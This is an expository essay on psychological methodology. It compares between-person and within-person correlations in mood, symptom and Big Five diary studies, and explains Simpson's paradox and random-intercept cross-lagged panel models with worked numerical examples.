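Fisher and colleagues emphasized the numbers in brackets most. The correlations varied 2.09 to 4 times as much from person to person as from one cross-section to another. These figures are ratios of standard deviations, although the researchers describe them in the abstract as a difference in variance. They concluded that literatures in the social and medical sciences may overestimate how accurate group estimates are.

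Hamaker and Ryan (2019), in *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*, objected that the two spreads measure different things. Individuals' correlations vary partly because people differ and partly because each correlation comes from a limited number of reports. The cross-sections all contain the same people, so if the process is stationary, their correlations vary only because each contains a limited number of people. The spread across cross-sections is a standard error, the amount an estimate would typically vary by chance if we repeated the measurement.

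We can check this with the usual approximation for the standard error of a correlation, which *Sampling variance of Pearson r in a two-level design* gives with *n* in place of *n* − 1:

SE ≈ (1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

For a correlation of .75 among 78 people, this is (1 − .5625) / √77, or about .05, and the observed spread was .07. For the other two pairs of symptoms, the formula gives .06 and .09, and the observed spreads were .08 and .11. For the remaining six pairs, it gives between .07 and .12, and the observed spreads were about the same or smaller. We would expect somewhat smaller spreads because the same people, with the same lasting differences, appear in every cross-section. So the spread across cross-sections is roughly what chance alone would produce.

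A standard error shrinks as a sample grows, but real differences between people don't. With 100 times as many people in the first sample, the spread across cross-sections would fall to about a tenth of its size, or .007. The ratio for depressed mood and loss of pleasure would rise from about 3 to about 33, even though the participants would be no more varied than before. The ratio of the variances (the squared spreads) would rise from about 11 to about 1,080.

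The same problem affects one of the more alarming figures in the original study. Fisher and colleagues wrote that only 68% of individual correlations fall in a range that group data would predict to cover 99.7%. They set the range at three standard errors on either side of the average, but a standard error measures how precisely we know the correlation across people, not how much individual correlations vary. Here, three standard errors are about one standard deviation of the individual correlations. With 100 times as many people, the range would cover only about 7% of individuals, so a more precise survey would seem to describe individuals less well.

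Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia (2019) responded in *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan: Within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates*. The correlation among the same 78 people does change from one occasion to the next, and the size of that change matters to a researcher who surveys them only once. In the first sample, the correlation changed slightly more than the formula predicts, so some of the instability there may be real. The extra change could also come from ratings bunched near zero, which make the formula less accurate. Either way, the instability of a group's correlation over time doesn't measure how much its members differ from one another.

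Another result from the original study fits Hamaker and Ryan's explanation. Fisher and colleagues repeated the heartbeat analysis with 900 cross-sections of the same 69 people instead of 69 cross-sections, and the spread was .09, compared with .08 before. The spread should stay about the same if it is a standard error, because a standard error depends on how many people are in each cross-section, not on how many cross-sections there are.

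The ratio can still help test whether everyone has the same correlation. Suppose the true correlation in the first sample were .47, both within each person and across people. The formula would give a spread of about .07 between individuals, with 130 reports each, and .09 between cross-sections, with 78 people each. The individual correlations should therefore vary slightly less than the group ones, but they varied about three times as much. This is evidence against everyone having the same correlation, but the ratio doesn't measure how much people's correlations differ.

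### How much people really differ

To estimate the real differences, we can remove the chance variation from the individual correlations themselves. For a correlation of .47 and 130 reports, the standard error is (1 − .2209) / √129, or about .07. Variances add, so the spread of people's true correlations is roughly:

√(.23² − .07²) ≈ .22

Sampling error therefore explains very little of the spread of .23. If the true correlations roughly follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of people have a correlation between .25 and .69, and only about one in ten has one as high as the .75 found across people.

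But 130 reports from one person contain less information than 130 independent ones. If Anna is gloomy at noon she is probably still gloomy at four, so the second report partly repeats the first. If *a* and *b* are the correlations of each feeling with itself at the previous report, a common approximation for the effective number of reports is:

n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

If both autocorrelations are .7, which is strong carry-over, 130 reports give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error then rises from .07 to .12, and the estimated real spread falls from .22 to .20. Sampling error could explain the whole observed spread only if the effective number of reports were about 12. Fisher and colleagues' own correction for carry-over also had little effect, reducing the observed spread from .23 to .22. In the heartbeat data, however, the same correction reduced the spread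 from .22 to .13, so carry-over accounted for much of the apparent difference between people.

We should be more careful about individuals at the extremes. The lowest correlation between depressed mood and worry was −.11. With 130 independent reports, the standard error near zero is about .09, so this person's true correlation could easily be zero or slightly positive. Some of the negative correlations between fear and avoidance may also be due to chance.

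A real difference in correlation also does not necessarily mean that the feelings are connected differently. A healthy participant who almost always puts the slider near zero has little variation in depressed mood, so careless movements of the slider make up a larger share of the variation in their ratings. This lowers the correlation even if low mood, when it comes, reduces their pleasure as much as it does anyone else's.

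### Comparing whole patterns of correlations

Comparing one pair of variables at a time can miss differences in structure. In the earlier example of four ratings with three different pairings, the average within-person correlation is .3 for every pair, the same as across people. The individual correlations are all either .9 or zero, and their spread of .42 shows that people differ. But we would have to look at several pairs in the same person to discover that the people in whom honesty goes with fairness are also the ones in whom kindness goes with patience.

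Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen (2025), in *Toward a Psychology of Individuals*, note that researchers have few quantitative methods for judging whether a structure found across people is likely to hold for individuals. They propose an ergodicity information index to estimate how much information we lose by describing everyone with the population's structure instead of their own. In the four-ratings example, the loss should be large because the population's single factor would leave out which ratings go together in each person. They combine the index with a "bottom-up" search for generalisations, which is close to Molenaar's advice to begin with individuals and then look for what they have in common.

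Neuroscientists also often compare brain activity and behaviour across people to test theories about what happens inside each brain. *Group-to-Individual Generalizability and Individual-Level Inferences in Cognitive Neuroscience*, a review of this practice, suggests that most processes in the field are neither homogeneous nor stationary. It concludes that findings across people are inappropriate for the inferences about individuals that many of these theories require, and recommends precision imaging to study individuals directly. The review gives good reasons not to assume that the two levels match. But as Adolf and Fried argued against Fisher and colleagues, a process can fail the test for ergodicity and still allow some inferences from groups to individuals, so researchers have to measure how far a particular group finding misleads about individuals.

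### Which measures agree best

In Fisher and colleagues' data, group and individual correlations matched most closely for positive and negative feelings. In the three smaller samples that measured these feelings, the average correlations at the two levels differed by no more than .08. For the symptoms, the differences were between .22 and .31. For heart rate and its variation with breathing, the difference was .04 before the correction for carry-over and .21 after it. Fisher and colleagues counted agreement in four of the nine comparisons, all of which involved the correlation between positive and negative feelings.

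This doesn't establish that group and individual correlations generally match better for feelings than for symptoms, because all three pairs of symptoms came from the first sample. That sample combined patients with healthy people, and patients are likely to have more depressed mood, worry and loss of pleasure. Combining the two groups raises the correlation across people without changing the correlations within each person, much as the newspaper readers raised the correlation between honesty and patience. Among patients alone, the correlation across people would probably have been lower and closer to their average within-person correlation.

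The Dutch data allow a better comparison because the same volunteers reported both high-arousal feelings, such as enthusiasm and nervousness, and low-arousal ones, such as calm and gloom. Group and individual correlations differed by .04 for the high-arousal feelings and by .20 for the low-arousal ones. The choice of people can't by itself explain why the gap was larger for low-arousal feelings, so agreement depends at least partly on which feelings researchers measure. This fits the view of Brose and colleagues that, for feelings, the gap between group and individual correlations is a matter of degree.

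Even the size of the difference is hard to interpret, because the average of people's own correlations is not quite the quantity that enters a cross-sectional correlation. Hamaker's *cross sectional correlation*, a set of worked examples, shows how far apart the two can be. In one example, two variables have a covariance of 1 in everybody. Half the people are steady, with a variance of 1.25 on both variables, and half are changeable, with a variance of 5. Their correlations are 1 / 1.25 = .8 and 1 / 5 = .2, so the average is .5. But if we pool everyone's departures from their own averages, the changeable people count for more:

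1 / ((1.25 + 5) / 2) = .32

If everyone also had the same means, a cross-section would give a correlation of .32 as well, which is .18 below the average individual correlation. Differences of this size in real data could therefore come from how much each person varies, from lasting differences between people's levels, or from both.

A group correlation can also be close to the average individual correlation and still be of little use for predicting one person. Among the people with personality disorders, positive and negative feelings had an average correlation of .05 within individuals and .01 across them, one of the best matches in the study. But the individual correlations had a standard deviation of .23, or about .21 after we subtract the sampling error for 94 reports each. About two thirds of these people would then have a true correlation between −.16 and .26. From a survey, we would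 conclude that good and bad feelings are unrelated, but some of these people feel fewer bad emotions when they feel more good ones, and others feel more of both at once.

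## Whether the Big Five appear in one person's daily life

A trait questionnaire covers more than moods. To find out whether Anna's day-to-day changes follow the Big Five, we would need her to rate herself on the same adjectives every day, and her ratings would have to vary enough to show a pattern.

### How much people vary around their own averages

In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States* (2023), Lindner, Stieger and colleagues asked 962 people to rate themselves between opposites such as "quiet" and "talkative" four times a day for six days. Differences between people accounted for only 16% of the variance in extraversion and 26% in neuroticism and agreeableness, and the rest was variation within people.

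The earlier range of .18 to .33 is close to Lindner's, but Bauditz and colleagues found larger between-person shares of variance in daily life, ranging from .48 for extraversion to .58 for agreeableness. In their online discussions, the shares ranged from .29 to .56. So although people vary a good deal around their own averages, we can't assume that most of the variance in every trait is within people.

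Part of the variation within a person is measurement error, such as careless movements of the slider. We can make a rough correction if we know the reliability of the within-person variation, meaning the proportion that a trait's items have in common:

corrected share = share / (share + (1 − share) × reliability)

In the online discussions, agreeableness had a share of .56 and a reliability of only .41, which gives a corrected share of .76. Extraversion had a share of .29 and a reliability of .71, which gives a corrected share of .37. Much of the apparent variation in agreeableness was either noise or specific to one of the two items that measured it.

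Item wording also affects how much a trait appears to vary. Lindner and colleagues suspect that extraversion varied most because "quiet – talkative" is more sensitive to the moment than an agreeableness item such as "distrustful – trusting". People can go from quiet to talkative within an hour, but their trust in others seldom changes that quickly. With different adjectives, the two traits might have looked equally changeable.

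None of these figures shows which states vary together. Anna's ratings could all rise and fall together, or each could vary independently, and the share of variance between people could be the same in both cases.

### Ninety days in the lives of 22 students

*The Big Five as states* (Borkenau and Ostendorf, 1998) is the classic study of which states go together. For 90 consecutive days, 22 students rated themselves on 30 adjectives that are markers of the Big Five. For each student, the researchers correlated every pair of adjectives across the 90 days and factor-analysed the 435 correlations.

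Borkenau and Ostendorf then rotated each student's factors to match the usual Big Five structure found across people as closely as possible. Factor analysis allows this because turning the axes doesn't change how well the factors reproduce the correlations. The rotation gave each student the best chance of matching, so a mediocre match afterwards is weak evidence for the Big Five in that student.

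When the researchers averaged the correlations over all 22 students, the factors largely matched those found across people, but the match was worse for individual students. The researchers concluded that the Big Five are useful for describing how a person changes from day to day, and recommended distinguishing sharply between the five-factor model and the trait approach. Anna's days could vary along the five dimensions even if she did not have five stable dispositions that caused the variation.

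But the average can match the Big Five even when the individual students don't, as in the earlier example of four ratings. Sampling error could also explain why the individual matches were worse. With 90 independent days, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about .11 for one student, but about .02 when averaged over 22 students. Even if all the students had exactly the same structure, chance would make each student's factors look less like the Big Five than the average did.

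Molenaar and Campbell reanalysed these diaries one person at a time and found the two, three or four factors mentioned earlier. According to Lundh, the factor loadings also differed from person to person, and Molenaar and Campbell concluded that the Big Five structure "cannot be generalized to the level of variation within each subject".

A student's data could show three factors instead of five for several reasons. If she was equally conscientious on all 90 days, conscientiousness would be locally irrelevant for her, in Borsboom's term. Two factors may also have merged. If she was warm on exactly the days when she was lively, agreeableness and extraversion would be one dimension in her, and we would expect her to be warmer whenever something made her livelier. A weak factor is also easy to miss in 90 days of data. We can't distinguish these cases by the number of factors.

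### Larger samples and personal networks

Later researchers have studied many more people. *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* (2022) tested daily scales of 20 and 10 items in three samples totaling 1,041 people. It used multilevel models to split each rating into the person's average and that day's departure from it, and to examine the structure of each part. Five factors fitted both parts well, though some of the scales had low reliability.

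This is good evidence that the Big Five describe the typical pattern of daily change. However, a standard multilevel factor analysis pools everyone's departures from their own averages and fits one within-person structure to all of them. It is larger and more precise than Borkenau and Ostendorf's averaged correlations, but it can hide individual differences in the same way.

Finding the same number of factors at both levels doesn't guarantee that the factors are the same, either. Büchner, Ewert and colleagues (2024) analysed 4,052 reports of self-compassion from 213 people in *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis*, and found evidence for two factors both between and within people. Researchers would also have to compare the loadings and the correlation between the factors at each level to know whether they are the same two factors.

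*Person-Fit to the Five Factor Model of Personality* reports a higher figure, finding the model adequate for 95% of 1,765 pairs of a person and a judge in four countries. The study tested whether a person's scores from one sitting resembled one another more on scales for the same trait than on scales for different traits. Anna would pass if she scored high on every agreeableness scale and low on every neuroticism scale, even if none of these scores rose and fell together in her diary.

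Other researchers draw a separate network for each person, with states as nodes and links showing how the states are related at one moment or from one report to the next. *Idiographic Traits* is part of this work, and found that only some people's structures stay consistent over time. Estimating a personal network takes a lot of data. Borkenau and Ostendorf's 30 adjectives have 435 possible links within a day and 900 from one day to the next (including each adjective's link to itself), but there are only 90 days of data from which to estimate them.

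One response is to look for links that people share while also allowing each person links of their own. *Person, Population, Mechanism. A Rejoinder to Critics* describes one such method, GIMME, which neuroscientists first used to map connections in the brain and psychologists have since applied to personality. It uses data from the whole group to improve the estimates for each person. *Adding Meaning and Context to Nodes and Edges*, a 2025 paper on networks in therapy, still describes the validity of personal networks as an open problem and notes that there are no guidelines for making sure they are useful in treatment. An unusual link in Anna's network could be a real peculiarity of hers, or it could have appeared by chance in the month she kept the diary.

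### Whether the same words measure the same thing

A person's structure can also look unusual because the items work differently in a diary. People who are generally helpful may also be considerate, which makes "helpful" a good marker of agreeableness across people. But Anna's answer on a given day may depend mainly on whether anybody needed help. "Helpful" would then vary separately from "considerate" in her diary, and we might wrongly conclude that she has no agreeableness factor, when the problem is only that "helpful" is a poor marker of it from day to day.

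*Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter* (Borsboom and Dolan, 2007) discusses a proposal by Nesselroade and colleagues to filter out each person's peculiarities, on the grounds that different items may be salient for the same construct in different people. But if each person may have their own items, we need some other reason to call the result agreeableness in all of them.

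Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, apply a stricter standard. Items are measurement invariant if people with the same level of a state give the same ratings, apart from random error, whoever they are and whatever the day. In their model, each rating has three parts:

rating = intercept + loading × state + remainder

The intercept is the rating we expect when the state is at zero. To compare two people, a researcher first fits a model in which the same adjectives belong to the same factors in both. The researcher then adds requirements one at a time, first equal loadings, then equal intercepts, and finally an equal spread in the remainders, and rejects any requirement that makes the fit much worse. Equal loadings suggest that the two people's days vary along the same dimension. If their intercepts differ, one of them gives higher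 ratings for the same underlying state, so we can't tell from the ratings who is more agreeable.

Adolf and colleagues tried this on three of the 22 students, using six adjectives for extraversion and six for agreeableness. The extraversion adjectives varied together reasonably well in each student. The agreeableness adjectives varied together much less, and some, including "helpful", had loadings close to zero. In one student, it was doubtful whether the agreeableness ratings reflected a single dimension.

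Even so, equal loadings were acceptable for every pair of students, but equal intercepts were not. For the first pair, requiring equal loadings removed ten parameters and raised the measure of misfit by 17 points. Requiring equal intercepts removed another ten and raised it by 176. It seems that these students' days varied along the same dimensions, although their average ratings were not comparable.

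This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers picked students whose ratings suited the model and assumed two factors without testing whether each student had them. With weak loadings and only 90 days of data, real differences between loadings are easy to miss.

The relation between a trait and its ratings can also change within one person. Adolf and colleagues asked whether one student's bad temper affected the agreeableness ratings directly, and not only by making the student less agreeable. One statistical test suggested a direct effect on at least one adjective, but the model without that effect did better on a criterion that penalises complexity more heavily.

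These comparisons are between one diary and another, so they don't show whether the agreeableness that varies within Anna is the same agreeableness that separates her from Ben. Hamaker, Schuurman and Zijlmans (2017) propose a test of this in *Using a few snapshots to distinguish mountains from waves*. They split each rating into four sources of variation: a trait that several items share, a stable remainder specific to the item, a shared state and a momentary remainder. They then test whether each item has the same loading on the trait as on the state.

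Suppose that "considerate", "good-natured" and "helpful" have loadings of 1, .8 and .8 on the trait but 1, .8 and .1 on the state. Only the loadings for "helpful" differ, so we could allow that difference and then compare how agreeableness relates to extraversion at the two levels. If the relation is now the same, the original difference came from measurement. If the two traits are still unrelated across people but closely related within them, the structure really differs. If the loadings differ for almost every item, we can't make the comparison, since we would have no good reason to give the trait and the state the same name.

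Splitting ratings in this way requires assumptions. In *The integrated trait-state model*, Hamaker, Nesselroade and Molenaar considered the assumptions of earlier models untenable given the data, and offered a model that can test them.

### Which states rise and fall together

All five groups of states recur when researchers pool many people's days, but in single people some groups are missing or have different markers. The evidence is mixed on whether extraversion is more robust than agreeableness. Extraversion held up better in the three students and in Bauditz and colleagues' online discussions, where its reliability was .71 and that of agreeableness was .41. But in their daily-life study, which had three items per trait, extraversion was the least reliable of the five traits within people, at .66. Agreeableness may have looked fragile because of the adjectives and settings used.

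We might also expect a simpler pattern, in which people are calmer, kinder and more diligent on their good days and worse in every respect on their bad ones. Lindner and colleagues' results fit this only in part. They correlated each state with where people were, whom they were with and what they were doing, relative to each person's own average:

| Situation | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
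|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | higher | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| With friends | lower | higher | higher | higher | no clear link |
| Working or studying | higher | lower | lower | lower | higher |

When people were alone, they rated themselves worse on all five traits. But when they were working, they were more conscientious, more tense and less agreeable. On days with a greater variety of activities than usual, they were less neurotic and more agreeable but also less conscientious. The links are weak. The strongest, between being with friends and extraversion, was .26, which accounts for about 7% of the variance. Because these links are between states and situations, they don't tell us how strongly the states correlate with one another, but they do show that diligence and kindness can move in opposite directions in the same person. The adjectives didn't include honesty, so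 we can't tell whether it behaves more like diligence or kindness.

In the online discussions, where everyone was in much the same situation, the desirable states rose and fell together more consistently. When participants saw a session as more positive than they usually did, they also described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and open. Mood could again account for some of this, a kind of bias Adolf and colleagues looked for.

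Other people can also change several of a person's states at once. Gundogdu, Finnerty and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, followed 54 employees of an Italian research centre for six weeks. The employees reported their states three times a day and wore badges that detected whom they were facing. Their agreeableness and emotional stability tended to become more like those of the colleagues they met, while their openness tended to become less similar.

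## Opposite signs between and within persons, and the models that separate them

In the diary studies, correlations across people were often stronger or weaker than those within one person. They can also have the opposite sign, so a correlation found in a survey can be in the wrong direction for everyone who answered it.

### Typing speed and errors

We can put numbers on the earlier example of typing, in which better typists are both faster and more accurate but hurrying leads to errors. Suppose we test a large group of typists many times, and measure speed and errors on scales where each has a variance of 1. For both variables, .7 of the variance lies between typists and .3 within them. The covariance of speed and errors is −.6 between typists and +.2 within them. Then:

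between-person correlation = −.6 / .7 = −.86

within-person correlation = .2 / .3 = .67

cross-sectional correlation = (−.6 + .2) / (.7 + .3) = −.4

If we tested each typist only once, we would find the correlation of −.4. We might then advise someone who makes too many errors to type faster, which would cause them to make even more.

The sign of the cross-sectional correlation depends on how much the typists differ in skill. If only 30% of the variance were between typists and the other two correlations stayed the same, testing each typist once would give a correlation of +.21. The correlation becomes negative when more than about 44% of the variance is between typists.

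One score can support opposite conclusions at the two levels because, as Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) explain in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, we compare it with a different average at each level. Suppose the group averages 60 words a minute and Priya averages 80. On a careful day she types 70 and makes almost no errors. She is slow and accurate compared with her own average, but fast and accurate compared with the group's.

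Ben-Shachar (2019) points out in *Accounting for Within- AND Between-Subject Effects* that a randomised experiment would avoid the problem. The typists assigned to type fast would be no more skilled than the rest, so they would make more errors.

### Reversals in real data

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs when an association in a whole population has the opposite direction in every subgroup. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate it with a simplified version of graduate admissions at Berkeley:

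| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty A | 820 of 900 (91%) | 680 of 700 (97%) |
| Faculty B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Both | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

Each faculty admitted a larger share of women than of men, but women applied more often to the faculty that rejected most of its applicants. In the typing example, each typist corresponds to a faculty, and that typist's tests correspond to the faculty's applicants.

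Psychologists have found the same reversal between speed and accuracy in many mental tasks.

Self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do a task, may be another case. Confident people usually perform better than less confident ones. In *The Changing Signs in the Relationships Among Self-Efficacy, Personal Goals, and Performance* (2001), Vancouver, Thompson and Williams had students play an analytic game repeatedly. When a student became more confident, they tended to do worse in the next game. Vancouver and his colleagues argued that the usual positive correlation arises because doing well makes people confident, and that confidence itself can lead people to try less hard.

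In other cases the sign differs from one person to another. In Schmitz and Skinner's study of schoolchildren, as Hamaker and Schuurman retell it, more effort led to better performance for most of the children, and better performance led to a stronger sense of control. But after feeling in control, some children tried harder while others eased off.

The sign can also change with age. Kievit and colleagues describe a study of 307 children and teenagers in which the thickness of the brain's cortex had no overall correlation with intelligence. The correlation was negative among the younger children and about +.3 in late childhood. All these correlations are across people, not within one child.

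One of their examples has since proved wrong. Van der Linden and colleagues had reported that students who changed their answers on a test went from wrong to right 8.5 times as often as from right to wrong, but that changing answers lowered students' expected scores at every level of ability. They later published an erratum because the data behind this conclusion were flawed. Brent Bridgeman then compared scores before and after the changes in the same dataset and found that the great majority of students had gained.

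Pooling data from different people can also create an association that none of them has. Basketball fans believe in a "hot hand", meaning that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Suppose one player makes 90% of her free throws and another makes 50%, and neither is affected by the previous shot. If we pool equal numbers of their shots, 76% of those that follow a hit go in, compared with 57% of those that follow a miss, because the better player made most of the hits. Kievit and colleagues report that Wardrop found a similar pattern in real free throws. The hot hand appeared in the pooled data, but the relation between one shot and the next differed from player to player.

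### How common reversals are

Nobody has a good estimate of how often these reversals occur. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation by Pavlides and Perlman, who filled tables like the one for Berkeley with random proportions and found a full reversal in 1.67% of them. Real data are not random, so the figure may be much higher or lower in psychology. Published cases don't provide a reliable estimate either, because striking reversals are easy to publish while confusing ones may go unpublished.

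Fisher and colleagues made nine comparisons across six samples, and in all nine the average within-person correlation had the same sign as the correlation across people. Some individuals' correlations had the opposite sign, even after allowing for chance. So, at least for moods and symptoms, a reversal in everyone seems much less common than a reversal in a minority. In *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science*, Moeller (2022) passes on Jens Asendorpf's suggestion to report what percentage of people show the pattern found in the group.

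Researchers could also overlook reversals in their own data. In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, participants read about a university like Berkeley and correctly identified which department was more selective, which one women preferred, and how well women did in each. Many still concluded from the overall figures that the university discriminated against women. Spellman found that people did better when a visual cue pointed to the underlying cause.

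Judea Pearl has shown that splitting data into groups can create misleading associations as well as remove them, for example if we split people by something that both variables influence. We need some idea of what causes what before we can choose the right comparison.

### Comparing each person with themselves

The simplest way to isolate the within-person association is to subtract each person's average from their scores, as we did for Carla and Dev. Statisticians call this centring. In the typing example, the centred scores have a slope of .2 / .3 = .67, so a typist who types one unit faster than usual makes .67 units more errors than usual.

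A fixed-effects model gives the same slope by letting every typist have their own intercept:

errorsᵢₜ = aᵢ + w × speedᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here *i* is the typist and *t* is the occasion. The intercept *aᵢ* absorbs everything about the typist that stays the same during the study, including unmeasured influences. The coefficient *w* is the within-person slope, and *eᵢₜ* is the residual for that occasion.

Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, apply this model to talkativeness and happiness. Extraverts talk more and may be happier anyway, which would produce a correlation across people even if talking had no effect on mood. Comparing each person with themselves at different times removes this influence, as long as extraversion and its effects stay constant. But only people whose talkativeness changes contribute to the estimate. The basic model is also biased if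 yesterday's happiness affects today's talkativeness, or if people's happiness follows different trends that are related to how talkative they are.

A within-between model keeps both levels and gives each its own coefficient:

errorsᵢₜ = c + w × (speedᵢₜ − mean speedᵢ) + b × mean speedᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

The constant *c* sets the overall level. In the typing example, *w* is again +.67. The coefficient *b* is −.86, so a typist whose average speed is one unit higher makes .86 units fewer errors on average. The term *uᵢ* covers the remaining lasting differences between typists. If we used raw speed as the only predictor, one coefficient would have to describe differences both between and within typists, and its sign would depend on how much of the variance came from each level.

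We can also compare two typists who are typing at the same speed but whose usual speeds differ by one unit. The difference in their errors is *b* − *w*, or −1.52. The typist who is usually faster makes fewer errors partly because she is more skilled and partly because she is typing more slowly than she usually does.

If typists respond differently to hurrying, we can replace the single slope *w* with a separate *wᵢ* for each typist. The model then estimates the average slope and how much individual slopes vary around it. For Schmitz and Skinner's schoolchildren, that variation would be more informative than the average.

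### The cross-lagged panel model

None of these models shows whether a change in honesty comes before or after a change in kindness. For this, psychologists usually run a panel study, in which the same people answer the same questions in several rounds, or waves. They often analyse it with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable from both variables at the previous wave:

kindnessₜ = a × kindnessₜ₋₁ + c × honestyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

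honestyₜ = b × honestyₜ₋₁ + d × kindnessₜ₋₁ + e′ₜ

We measure all scores from the group's average at that wave. The coefficients *a* and *b* describe how far people keep their position relative to others. The cross-lagged coefficient *c* describes how honesty last time predicts kindness now among people who were equally kind last time. If *c* is .2 and two people were equally kind last time, the one who was a point more honest then should now be .2 points kinder. Many researchers have treated a positive *c* as a sign that honesty causes kindness, and compared *c* with *d* to see which trait has more influence.

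Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that the model can give the wrong answer about whether there is an effect, which direction is stronger, and whether an effect is positive or negative. This happens when people have lasting differences that the model doesn't represent.

An invented example shows how. Suppose half the variance in honesty and half the variance in kindness comes from people's stable levels, and the stable levels have a correlation of .6. The rest is random variation from wave to wave, unrelated to anything. No trait affects the other. Kindness then correlates .5 with kindness at the previous wave and .3 with honesty, and the two traits correlate .3 at the same wave. The model's coefficient would be:

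c = (.3 − .5 × .3) / (1 − .3²) = .16

By symmetry, *d* is also .16. In studies of about 230 people, each coefficient would be statistically significant roughly four times in five, and researchers might conclude that the traits reinforce each other. This is the same mistake as with the hot hand. A single kindness score is an imperfect measure of someone's stable kindness, so their honesty score adds information about it. Honesty therefore helps predict future kindness without influencing it.

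We can often see signs of stable differences between people before fitting a model. If scores depended only on the previous wave, correlations should fade quickly as the gap between waves grows. Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False* (2020) reports correlations of .43, .45 and .40 between depression scores one, two and three waves apart. Under that assumption, the correlation should have dropped from .43 to about .18 and then .08. The lack of a steep decline suggests that some people are persistently more depressed than others.

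### Adding random intercepts

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman's alternative is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It first splits each score into three parts:

kindnessᵢₜ = mₜ + Kᵢ + kᵢₜ

honestyᵢₜ = nₜ + Hᵢ + hᵢₜ

Here *mₜ* and *nₜ* are the group's averages at wave *t*. The random intercepts, *Kᵢ* and *Hᵢ*, are how far the person's stable levels lie from those averages. What remains, *kᵢₜ* and *hᵢₜ*, is how far the person is from their own expected score at that wave. The cross-lagged equations then apply only to these remainders:

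kᵢₜ = a × kᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + c × hᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ

hᵢₜ = b × hᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + d × kᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + e′ᵢₜ

The coefficients have the same letters as before but different meanings. Now *a* describes how long a person's unusually high or low kindness lasts. If Anna was a point more honest than usual at the last wave and as kind as usual, *c* is how much kinder than usual we should expect her to be now. The correlation between *Hᵢ* and *Kᵢ* is the between-person association. In the invented example, the model would correctly give a between-person correlation of .6 and cross-lagged coefficients of zero, apart from sampling error.

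The model needs at least three waves of data, as *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* (2025) notes. Two variables measured at two waves give 10 variances and covariances, but the model has 13 unknowns. Three waves give 21 variances and covariances for 20 unknowns.

The two models can give very different impressions of the same data. *Spousal concordance and interdependence in depression among older adults* (2026) applied both to married couples in China, England and the United States, with each couple taking the place of a person. The older model fitted poorly in all three countries, and the one with random intercepts fitted well. Husbands' and wives' stable levels of depression correlated at .52, .42 and .31, respectively. But once the model separated out these stable levels, a rise in one spouse's depression hardly predicted a later rise in the other's. The coefficients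 in China and the United States were at most .03 and not significant. In England they were .03 and .06, and significant. With a different way of handling missing answers, the American coefficients were also significant, at .04 and .06.

Other models make different assumptions about the stable part. In the dynamic panel model that Rohrer and Murayama describe, stable influences affect the scores at every wave, and these effects carry over to later waves through *a* and *b*. The random-intercept model instead adds the stable level separately, so *a* and *b* do not carry it forward.

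### Dynamic structural equation models

With dozens of reports from each person, researchers can go further and let the process itself differ between people. Dynamic structural equation models combine time-series analysis, which studies how one report depends on earlier ones, with multilevel analysis, which studies how people differ:

kᵢₜ = aᵢ × kᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + cᵢ × hᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ

The coefficients now have a subscript *i*, so each person has their own carry-over and cross-lagged effect. Hamaker and Hoekstra give an example in which the correlation between anxiety on one day and the next is .36 for one person and close to zero for another. A random-intercept panel model would normally give both people the same coefficient. A dynamic model can estimate a different coefficient for each, and can also relate these coefficients to other differences between people, such as how depressed they are. It uses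 the group's data to stabilize each person's estimates, so someone with few reports will get coefficients close to the group average.

### The dispute over the older panel model

Psychologists still disagree about when to add random intercepts. Richard Lucas is among the strongest critics of the older model, which omits them. In *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, Lucas (2023) ran simulations with assumptions he considered realistic and found that the model was very likely to produce cross-lagged effects where none existed and sometimes underestimated real ones.

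A test with real data supports him. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* took random pairs of variables with cross-sectional correlations between .20 and .70 from a large longitudinal study. The older model gave at least one significant effect in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than in published research. Models that allowed for stable traits or momentary states gave fewer significant effects. Some of the variables may really influence each other, so 98% is not the rate of false findings. But passing the test is very weak evidence of a cause if nearly any two correlated variables pass it.

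Ulrich Orth and his colleagues have defended the older model for some questions, such as whether people who have had low self-esteem for years are at greater risk of depression than people who have had high self-esteem for years. Random intercepts remove this comparison from the cross-lagged coefficients, which then describe only the effects of temporary ups and downs. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports the same argument from the older model's advocates, who point out that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences.

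The defence works for prediction. In the invented example, among people who are equally kind today, those who are a point more honest will be .16 points kinder on average next time, so a researcher forecasting kindness should take honesty into account. But making someone more honest would not make them kinder, because neither trait affects the other. A researcher who uses the older model to study causes has to account for the stable differences between people in some other way.

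It can do so if researchers measure the relevant influences. *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* (Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2022) distinguishes two strategies: adjusting for measured influences, and using latent variables such as random intercepts to stand in for stable influences that were not measured. In the paper's simulations, the older model was biased when it left out an influence. The models with latent variables depended heavily on their exact assumptions, and were biased when the data came from a process that did not match them.

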